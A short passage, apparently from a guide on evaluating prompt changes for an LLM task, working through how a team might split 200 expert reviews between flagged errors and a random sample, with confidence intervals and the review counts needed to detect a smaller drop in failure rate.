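Suppose the team spends 200 reviews on flagged outputs and asks the experts for a comment and the right category whenever an output is wrong. It gets about 100 explained errors, writes a few prompts that address the most common ones, and picks the prompt that does best on the stored letters. It spends the other 200 reviews on a random sample of the new prompt's outputs. If the new prompt has cut the failure rate from 10% to 5%, the experts will typically find 10 errors, which gives a confidence interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. The interval will fall entirely below 10% about 70% of the time. If the new prompt has only cut the rate to 8%, the team needs about 1,660 fresh reviews, or more than four months of the budget,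 to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, even if it knows the old rate exactly.
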